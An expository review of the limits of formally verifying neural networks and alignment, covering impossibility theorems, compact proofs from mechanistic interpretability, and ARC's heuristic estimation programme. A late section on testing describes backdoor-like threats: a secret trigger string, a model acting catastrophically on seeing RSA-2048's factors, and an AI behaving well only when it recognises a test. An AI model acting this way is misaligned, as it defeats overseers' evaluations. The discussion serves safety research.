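Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, claims an impossibility result about certifying that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues its intended objectives. According to the March version, no procedure can be sound, general and tractable (finishing in polynomial time) all at once. A general procedure must certify every aligned system, and its certificates must cover an unlimited set of inputs. The May version, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, replaces generality with completeness and relies on two barriers instead of three.

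The complexity results depend mostly on the demand that the verifier certify every aligned system. This forces it to handle the worst cases, including networks that encode logic puzzles. Engineers don't need that. A certifier could accept only systems that come with a machine-checkable proof of limited length. It would be sound and fast, and its certificates could cover every input. Neither version of the paper rules this out. The May version discusses giving up completeness only by restricting the inputs, which overlooks the option that seL4 and CompCert used.

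Rice's theorem applies because the set of inputs is unlimited. In the May version, Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation). For a finite network on a digital computer, the only barrier is then worst-case running time, and that barrier depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

The barrier that Agarwal dropped in May concerned networks that compute the same function with different internal activity. The March version assumes that alignment depends only on what a system computes, but also that two systems computing the same function can differ in alignment. These assumptions contradict each other, so dropping the barrier was an improvement.

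The other surviving barrier is statistical. A sound verifier that tests $n$ inputs must fail to certify some systems that should be certified. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that has the weights can cover a whole box of inputs with a single interval calculation instead of testing them one at a time.

Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then tested it with interval arithmetic. This certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, but for the whole square it gave a lower bound of only 0.0002. The gap comes from using a crude method on a tiny network, although Agarwal presents it as the gap that the theorem guarantees. The 32 units divide the plane with straight lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so a complete verifier could check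 the whole square with at most 529 easy calculations.

### A program that consults its own verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use stricter definitions and prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

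In the simplest case, the system $A$ judges whether programs stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs $A$ on its own code. If $A$ answers that the program stops, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe $A$ can't answer "it stops", since that would make the answer false, so the program stops. People who assume that $A$ is safe can prove this, but $A$ can never report it.

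The proof is valid, but it depends on the word "every" in the definition of AGI. $A$ fails on a program built around $A$, but $A$ may still solve every problem anyone cares about. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result concerns worst cases and that looser definitions might allow all three properties to hold together. The proof also doesn't rule out establishing that $A$ is safe. It makes no use of weights, so it applies equally if $A$ is a handwritten symbolic program.

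## Shorter proofs from understanding the network's mechanism

Worst-case theorems don't settle whether trained networks have structure a proof could use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such structure by trying to describe, step by step, how a trained network's weights turn an input into an answer. If premise 1 is true, they should find nothing that helps with a proof.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how small transformers perform a simple task. They used that explanation to write proofs of the models' performance that are much shorter than proofs that check every input.

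### A theorem about accuracy

The networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no ReLU units and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average they answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly. If $M(t)$ is a network's answer to the sequence $t$, the theorem to prove is

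$$\Pr_{t}\,[\,M(t) = \max(t)\,] \;\ge\; b,$$

where every sequence is equally likely and $b$ should be as large as possible.

The proof combines a program that calculates $b$ from a network's weights with a pen-and-paper argument that $b$ never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The written argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

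Some proofs of this kind need no understanding of the network. A program that always returns 0 is correct but useless. A program that runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, finds the exact accuracy, and one that runs it on half of them can prove a lower bound of at most 50%. In the March 2025 interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Daniel Filan that the full check takes about a minute. But each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64, so checking a network that reads twenty numbers would take more than $10^{28}$ times as long.

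An explanation of the network is useful for proof if it gives a better bound for the same amount of work. The program has to compute the bound as if everything the explanation leaves out pushed every answer as far as possible in the wrong direction. A bad explanation therefore makes the bound weaker but still valid.

### How the networks find the largest number

An attention head gives each number in the sequence a score $s_i$. It converts the scores into shares that are proportional to $e^{s_i}$ and add up to 1, then adds the contributions of the four numbers, weighted by their shares. The network then computes a total for each possible answer from 0 to 63 and returns the answer with the highest total.

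Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on how large the number is. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one, so a number gets about 3.4 times the share of the number just below it. They checked this with singular value decomposition, which splits the table of scores into a sum of simple patterns. The strongest pattern, in which the score rises with the number, was about 620 times as strong as the next.

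Each number then mostly raises its own total, so the network copies whichever number has the largest share. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.012% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers barely matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the scores that depends on position, the average accuracy hardly changed. The last number also has a direct path to the output that bypasses the attention head, but this path has very little effect.

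The sequence 50, 49, 49, 49 is about as hard as the task gets. The average figures give 50 a share of about 53% and the three 49s together the remaining 47%, so 50 should still win.

The 8,320 weights therefore carry out a procedure that can be described in one sentence: give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. This kind of organisation is inconsistent with premise 1. But the weights follow the procedure only approximately, and a proof has to account for the difference.

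### From sequences to triples

The first saving comes from the way attention combines the numbers. Suppose the largest number in a sequence is $m$, and ignore position for the moment. The network prefers $m$ to a wrong answer $c$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{s_i}\, g_c(t_i) > 0,$$

where $g_c(t_i)$ is the amount by which the number $t_i$ favours $m$ over $c$, with the effect of the direct path included. Each number in the sequence contributes one term, and for a fixed last number the terms don't affect one another.

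In the sequence 12, 7, 50, 31, either 12 or 7 has the lower term for any given wrong answer. Replacing the number that has the higher term with a second copy of the other cannot increase the sum, and gives either 12, 12, 50, 31 or 7, 7, 50, 31. If the network answers both correctly, it must also answer the original sequence correctly. So the program only needs to check sequences described by their largest number, their last number and at most one other value. There are at most $64^3$, or 262,144, combinations of these three values, each with a few versions depending on how often the third value appears.

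Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. The program also uses the worst case for the order of the numbers, and it saves work by multiplying the weight matrices together once and reusing the results. It needs about $2^{25}$ operations, compared with $2^{47}$ for running the network on every sequence, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. By their formula, twenty numbers take only about 25 times as much work as four, though the proof for the loop that finds a maximum doesn't grow.

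To check fewer than $64^3$ cases, the program has to use more of the mechanism. A number far below the largest gets almost no attention, so the program can treat all such numbers together and assume that the one with the worst effect is present. This sub-cubic proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations and proves that the network is correct on at least 70.2% of sequences. Proving the same figure by running the network on 70% of the sequences would take tens of millions of times as many operations.

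### What the cheaper proofs lose

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every network: checking every input, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof that differ in how they handle the unexplained parts. The choice of variant greatly affected the bound but hardly changed the amount of computation needed.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
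| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without shifting averages | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated, careful error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 |
| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated, crude error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 |

"Shifting averages" is a trick for parts of the network that partly cancel out. Suppose one part contributes $10y$ and another contributes $-10y$ plus a small amount that depends on something else, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The total is always close to 0. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 from the first and about −10 from the second, although these require different values of $y$. If the program first moves the second part's average, $-10y$, into the first part, the large terms cancel and only the small amount needs a worst-case estimate. Without this trick, the proved accuracy falls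 by half.

In the last row of the table, the program replaces the direct path with a simple approximation and uses a crude limit for the error. It can then guarantee correct answers for only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, even though the direct path has almost no influence on what the networks answer. The networks are unchanged, and the explanation of how they find the largest number is just as good as before. The theorem is nearly worthless because the program cannot show that the direct path is unimportant without much more computation.

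Gross and colleagues also estimated how much of each network's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained by counting the parameters still free under the proof's structural assumptions. The count was $2^{30}$ for checking every sequence and between $2^{12}$ and $2^{14}$ for the other proofs in their comparison. Longer proofs tended to rely on less understanding of the network. Proofs of the same length tended to give better bounds for networks whose scores were closer to the single rising pattern.

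Gross made a stronger claim in the interview, that finding proofs of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete". The experiment is weak evidence for this, because all 102 strategies came from people who set out to use an explanation, and a machine search might find short proofs that nobody understands. α,β-CROWN already proves local robustness without explaining what the units do. But the explanation clearly did help to prove a property of all possible inputs, since the most compact proofs gave trivial bounds without it.

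### Why small errors become large ones

The table of scores is the product of four smaller matrices of weights. If the program approximates the whole table by its strongest pattern and bounds the error carefully, the proof still guarantees 67.5% accuracy. Approximating each of the four matrices separately would take less computation. The errors in these approximations are also small, but the program has no information about how they combine, so it has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

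Depth makes this worse. Suppose, for example, that a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 in no particular pattern. Each input has an error of 0.01, up or down at random. Each output then adds up 100 errors of size 0.001. About half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel and leave an error of around 0.01. In the worst case, all 100 have the same sign and the error is 0.1. After five such layers, the typical error is still around 0.01, but the worst-case limit, which grows tenfold with each layer, is 1,000.

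The true errors almost certainly stay well below that limit, because errors that line up with the weights of one output usually don't line up with those of the others. But the program needs a short reason why this holds for these particular weights, and the weights have no pattern that provides one. Multiplying the matrices together would reveal the true error, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that work, and ReLU units between the layers would prevent doing it in a single step. Interval bounds become useless in deep networks for much the same reason.

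Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise, and suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, premise 1 is wrong about the mechanism behind the network's behaviour but close to right about what remains once that mechanism has been explained, and a proof has to account for both.

### Clock arithmetic

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU units, which Gross considers among the hardest parts of a network to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units. The transformer adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 plus 30 is 11. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the ReLU layer, but had established what the layer does only by running it on every input.

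Yip and colleagues found that the units carry out numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. The units fall into a few groups, each with its own frequency $k$ (a multiple of $2\pi/59$). Every unit in a group has an angle $\phi$, and supplies one rectangle for the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

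Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $c$ is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum, so the network can find the sum by comparing the totals for different values of $c$.

This explanation gives a short proof because a rectangle's error depends on its width and the curve's steepness. Yip and colleagues separated out the linear part of the ReLU, which is easy to handle exactly. The slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2 for any $a$, $b$ and $c$, so a single pass through the units limits the error for all 59 × 59 inputs. For the network they studied most closely, they proved that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of how rectangles that are too wide in one place make up for gaps in another.

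This theorem covers one step of the calculation. It does not establish how often the network adds correctly, and 70% is a large error. But it shows that ReLU units can together perform a function that a proof can use, even when no unit does anything recognisable alone. The network was also not an isolated case. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every unit used matching frequencies for its input and output, as the explanation requires.

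### Two rival explanations put to the test

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to judge between explanations. Their networks have one hidden layer and are given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. They learn to name the rearrangement that results from doing both in turn. Two earlier teams had studied this task and given different explanations of what such networks do.

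Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both teams had missed. If a network followed their explanation exactly, its margin for the correct answer over the best wrong one would be the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A program can therefore build this idealised network and find the margin by running it once. For each pair, the program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

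Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and got a bound close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for nearly all the others. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. When they examined the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. For example, some lacked certain units that the symmetry requires. The bound had revealed networks that they did not really understand, although these networks seemed to fit the earlier descriptions.

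The best proof they could build from one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. They note that a good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad one may only mean that someone did a poor job of turning the explanation into a proof.

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and gradually became a way to measure explanations, because proofs about large models are so hard to obtain. He also thinks people could grade an AI system's explanation of a network by the length of the proof and the strength of its bound, without having to trust the system.

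### Using a verifier to check the explanation

More recent work instead uses existing verifiers to prove that an explanation is accurate. Many explanations in mechanistic interpretability are circuits, small parts of the network that are supposed to be responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers usually fix everything outside it at constant values and check whether the outputs stay about the same on a sample of inputs.

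Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a region. Let $f$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit with the rest held constant. They require

$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region},$$

where the region consists of small boxes around chosen inputs. To prove this, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and ask α,β-CROWN whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than $\delta$. A second version of the test also lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they could reach in the region, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice of constants.

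In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on image networks, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after even tiny changes to the input. The circuits they found with the verifier come with a proof that they match the full network throughout the region.

They also show that it is hard to tell whether a circuit is as small as possible. For example, a network that takes inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and should output $x_2$ might have a circuit with three parts that compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, combined by exclusive or. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the circuit still works if both are removed. But removing any single part breaks it, so a search that removes one part at a time would never find the smaller circuit.

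Like local robustness proofs, these proofs cover only small regions, and the verifier has to handle a circuit as well as the network. They also guarantee only that the circuit agrees with the network, and the network itself may be wrong.

Two other papers from 2026 offer guarantees about explanations. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove that a circuit for a concept such as "African crocodile" stays the same under limited edits to the set of images used to find it. Their method leaves out unstable parts, including one that responded to birds, and its circuits have up to 80% fewer components than those from ordinary methods. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* examines how easily the simplified networks that researchers substitute for real ones can stop being faithful, and a proof assistant checked its theorems.

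### Can the method reach larger networks?

The compact proofs by Gross, Yip and Wu and their colleagues all concern single-layer networks. A computer can run through all the inputs for each task in a minute or two, so nobody needed the proofs to find out whether the networks work. The proofs are valuable because they show that the method is possible.

Gross is fairly hopeful about larger proofs. He told Filan that he had not yet met a "fundamental total obstacle" to them, but that noise is the biggest problem. Some of the noise comes from weights that do nothing useful, and he was advising projects that retrain a network to suppress them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on this idea of adjusting networks to match their interpretation. The seL4 team similarly rewrote code that made their proof awkward. Adjusting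 the network seems the most promising response to structureless noise, because it removes the noise, so there is no need to prove anything about it.

Other noise is harder to remove because it comes from parts that matter elsewhere in the network. Large networks store many features as directions in the same space, and these directions interfere with one another. The interference is usually small, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But to prove that it is small, a program would have to compare every pair of directions, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 features. Gross suggests arranging the directions systematically, so that a general argument covers all the pairs. Nobody designs a network's features by hand, so training would have to produce this arrangement without making the network worse at its task.

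He was also working on proofs based on crosscoders, which are small networks trained to describe the activity in all the layers of a larger one as a combination of a few features. A crosscoder could supply most of an explanation automatically. The proof would still have to bound the crosscoder's errors and follow them through the network, where they can build up as before.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for judging explanations, but they write that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the original experiment, is more pessimistic. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the experiment, calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC would rather have explanations without proofs,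 so that people can assume small errors cancel until they have a reason to think otherwise.

The results so far fit ARC's view better than Gross's. The sub-cubic proof lost about 30 percentage points of accuracy on a one-layer network whose mechanism people understood well, and worst-case errors tend to multiply with each further layer. Retraining could change this, but showing that it has would require a useful bound for a network with several layers.

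## Reasoned estimates and statistical bounds in place of proofs

ARC argues that proof is too strict a standard for claims about large networks. Where the parts of a network interact without any pattern, the prover has to show that no harmful pattern exists, and mathematicians rarely know how to prove that a pattern is absent.

Mathematicians widely believe that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros in the long run, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has found a reason for zeros to be more or less common than other digits, so the sensible estimate is one in ten. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who argues that any bias in the digits would be an outrageous coincidence unless it had a cause, and that a cause would probably have left some sign in the first million digits.

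ARC wants to reason about neural networks in the same way. It calls the result a heuristic explanation, which is a reasoned estimate that assumes no structure beyond what people have already identified. The compact proofs had to assume the worst case for small errors, but a heuristic explanation assumes that the errors' signs are unrelated and estimates that they mostly cancel.

ARC tried this on the trained networks that find the largest of four numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were.

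### What a revisable conclusion gives up

If each input to the logical formula "($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$)" is independently true half the time, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Someone who treats the brackets as unrelated would therefore estimate that the formula is true 1/16 of the time. But $x_2$ appears in both brackets, and the formula is true whenever all three inputs are, which is 1/8 of the time. The estimate was reasonable for someone who hadn't noticed the shared input, but it was too low by a factor of two.

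A valid proof can't go wrong like this, because nothing learned later about a system can make a proved statement false. New information can overturn a heuristic explanation, which also comes with no limit on its error. That error can be enormous when the estimate concerns a rare event. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. About 3 million runs of the system would be enough to estimate this, whereas observing a single catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

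ARC proposes searching for structure thoroughly enough that the remaining assumptions are safe, but nobody yet knows how thorough the search must be.

### Surprise accounting

If an explanation is not a proof, people need another way to judge how good it is. ARC proposes to measure how surprising the network's behaviour remains once they have the explanation. An event with probability $p$ counts as $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads is 1 bit and ten heads in a row are 10 bits. The explanation has a cost too, because each feature of the network that fits it for no apparent reason is another coincidence:

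$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Without the first term, somebody could "explain" any behaviour by listing it.

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates with some NOT gates among them. The bottom half is another such tree that takes the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

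| What somebody has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Eight inputs have $2^8 = 256$ combinations. Without an explanation, the output for each could equally well be TRUE or FALSE, so specifying them all takes 256 bits.

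An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and each TRUE output then takes only $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415, bits.

Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one connection has a NOT gate, and in the seven later pairs either both have one or neither does. Accounting for these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits. They make the two halves differ slightly more often than chance, which raises the estimated probability of TRUE from 75% to about 78%, but the total number of bits hardly changes.

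Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Specifying this takes another 7 bits. Since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half is the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

The accounting is useful because it can help show that an explanation is incomplete. Noticing the final OR gate cuts the total by more than half, but the remaining 106 bits are a sign that something is still missing. The last explanation is also a proof, though ARC doesn't expect explanations to be proofs in general.

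The method depends on people having already observed the behaviour. Somebody had to know that the circuit always outputs TRUE before the leftover bits could look suspicious. If a network fails so rarely that nobody has seen it fail, there may be no leftover surprise to show that the explanation has missed the cause. ARC expects that it will need to build explanations while the network trains, so that they also reflect how the weights came about, including how any deliberately hidden behaviour got there.

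### The matching-sampling principle

ARC now judges its methods by whether they can compete with random testing. To estimate a network's average output, people usually run it on random inputs and average the results. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The matching-sampling principle claims that for every type of network there is an estimator $G$ that does at least as well by reasoning from the weights. Whatever the weights $\theta$ are, some explanation $\pi$, at most about as long as the weights themselves, allows $G$ to achieve

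$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Here $M_\theta$ is the network, $x$ is a random input, and $c$ is a randomly chosen context that selects one question about the network from many. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

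The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a crude explanation predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer $100/2^n$, because it hasn't deduced from the structure that the other inputs behave like those 100. This discards good evidence. ARC accepts that because it expects that a method which can match sampling on every network without such evidence will greatly outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

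The principle is a conjecture, and it is still imprecise because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" yet. Its support comes from special cases. ARC reports algorithms that compete with sampling on several problems about random objects, such as estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logic puzzle. To use the principle in practice, people would also have to find the explanation, which ARC hopes will take no longer than training the network.

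### The no-coincidence conjecture

According to Premise 1, a network's weights have no organisation that a proof could use. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is nearly the opposite, although it concerns logic circuits and would provide something weaker than a proof.

The circuits take $3n$ bits and return $3n$ bits, and they are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The surprising property is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of that kind. If the outputs were random, each would end in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance that none of them does is about

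$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$ that is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier that reads a circuit together with a polynomial-length explanation of why the circuit has the property. Every circuit with the property has some explanation that the verifier accepts, while 99% of random circuits have none. The verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance isn't a proof. If it had to reject all such circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

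The conjecture is open. ARC suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) explains that the conjecture's truth would be evidence that rare behaviour comes with structure people can detect, but that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and people should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC acknowledges that a refutation might change its research direction.

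Dunbar and Aaronson also looked for a version about neural networks. The argument from coincidence requires circuits whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so they worked out when wide networks with random weights behave that way. Ordinary ReLU networks don't, because their outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4, from every ReLU's output fixes this. The surprising property they propose for such networks is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative.

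### Estimating a random network's average output

ARC's most complete result so far is about layered networks, of the kind described at the start, with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output over inputs from a normal distribution (the bell curve), without running the network.

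The small network from the discussion of verifiers shows how this is possible. It computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $y = h_1+h_2$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $v$ has mean $\sqrt{v/(2\pi)}$, so each hidden unit averages about 0.56 and $y$ averages about 1.13.

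The average output is harder to estimate in the next layer. Suppose that layer contains the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$. The difference $h_1-h_2$ has mean 0 and variance of about 1.36, but it isn't normally distributed, because each hidden unit is exactly zero half the time. Treating the difference as normal gives an average output of 0.47 for the unit, but the true average is 0.40.

To correct such errors, Wu and colleagues keep track of cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some chosen order $K$ through the network:

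1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each weight matrix $W$, it turns the means $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$, with a similar rule for higher orders.
3. At each layer of ReLU units, it approximates the ReLU by a polynomial and calculates the new cumulants from that, leaving out the higher terms.
4. At the output, it returns the estimated means.

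In a wide network, each unit adds up many weakly related numbers, so the sums are nearly normally distributed and the omitted terms are small. For a network of width $n$ with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of the method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is longer by a factor of $n$. The theorem applies to the average over random weights and assumes polynomial activation functions and an $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/n^2$ or smaller.

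Their experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers the advantage was around a thousandfold, but with eight, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is often slower than sampling in elapsed time, and attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

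The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Once an event's probability falls below $1/N$, an estimate from $N$ sampled runs is less accurate than guessing zero. Their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs and had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times below that limit.

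### Trained networks

All the networks in these experiments are untrained, with random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the method leaves those terms out. ARC proposes giving the algorithm advice about which cumulants to track, and updating that advice at each step of training.

ARC has not claimed a comparable result for trained networks. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC's 2026 *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". An earlier project estimated the probabilities of rare events in more complicated models. A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods using the models' internals beat naive sampling. But the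 best estimates came from importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. In August 2026 a participant used a language model to help compile *A technique census of Phase 1* from contestants' published write-ups. According to the census, improved forms of sampling beat the cumulant methods on networks with 32 layers, and ARC's own third-order cumulant method became unstable. The leading contestants had not published their methods, so the census may have missed better ones.

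In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He notes that nobody can yet predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve problems from a simple distribution without running it.

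### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Running the network does give a guarantee of its own. Suppose testers draw 10,000 inputs independently from some distribution and the network handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003.$$

So the testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would finish without a failure. The calculation doesn't use the weights, so it works equally well for a network of any size, a symbolic program or a human clerk, and premises 1 and 2 don't prevent it.

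However, the bound applies to the average over the tested distribution. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day could fail 30,000 times a day and still be within the bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Random tests can also miss a whole class of failures. For example, Bak and Tran's simulated encounters produced no near miss at high speed, but their backward search found one.

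Attackers are a worse problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose a network misbehaves whenever a prompt contains one particular string of 20 tokens. Ordinary users will practically never type it, so the failure rate is close to zero and the bound is true, but anyone who knows the string can make the network fail every time. In some cases testers couldn't produce the dangerous input. ARC gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has been able to factorise. A capable AI system may also recognise a test and behave well for that reason, in which case its test results are poor evidence of how it behaves in use.

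Heuristic estimates share some of these limits. Wu and colleagues estimate an average over normally distributed inputs, so a tiny probability under that distribution does not protect against someone who chooses the input. ARC proposes searching for the distribution on which the network does worst and training the network against it. That would require good estimates for distributions that nobody can sample from.

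### What would overturn each kind of assurance

If an engineer proves that a network's output never exceeds 1, new discoveries about the weights can't overturn the proof, because it already covers those exact weights. The proof offers no protection if the specification was wrong, or if part of the trusted base was faulty, as happened with CompCert.

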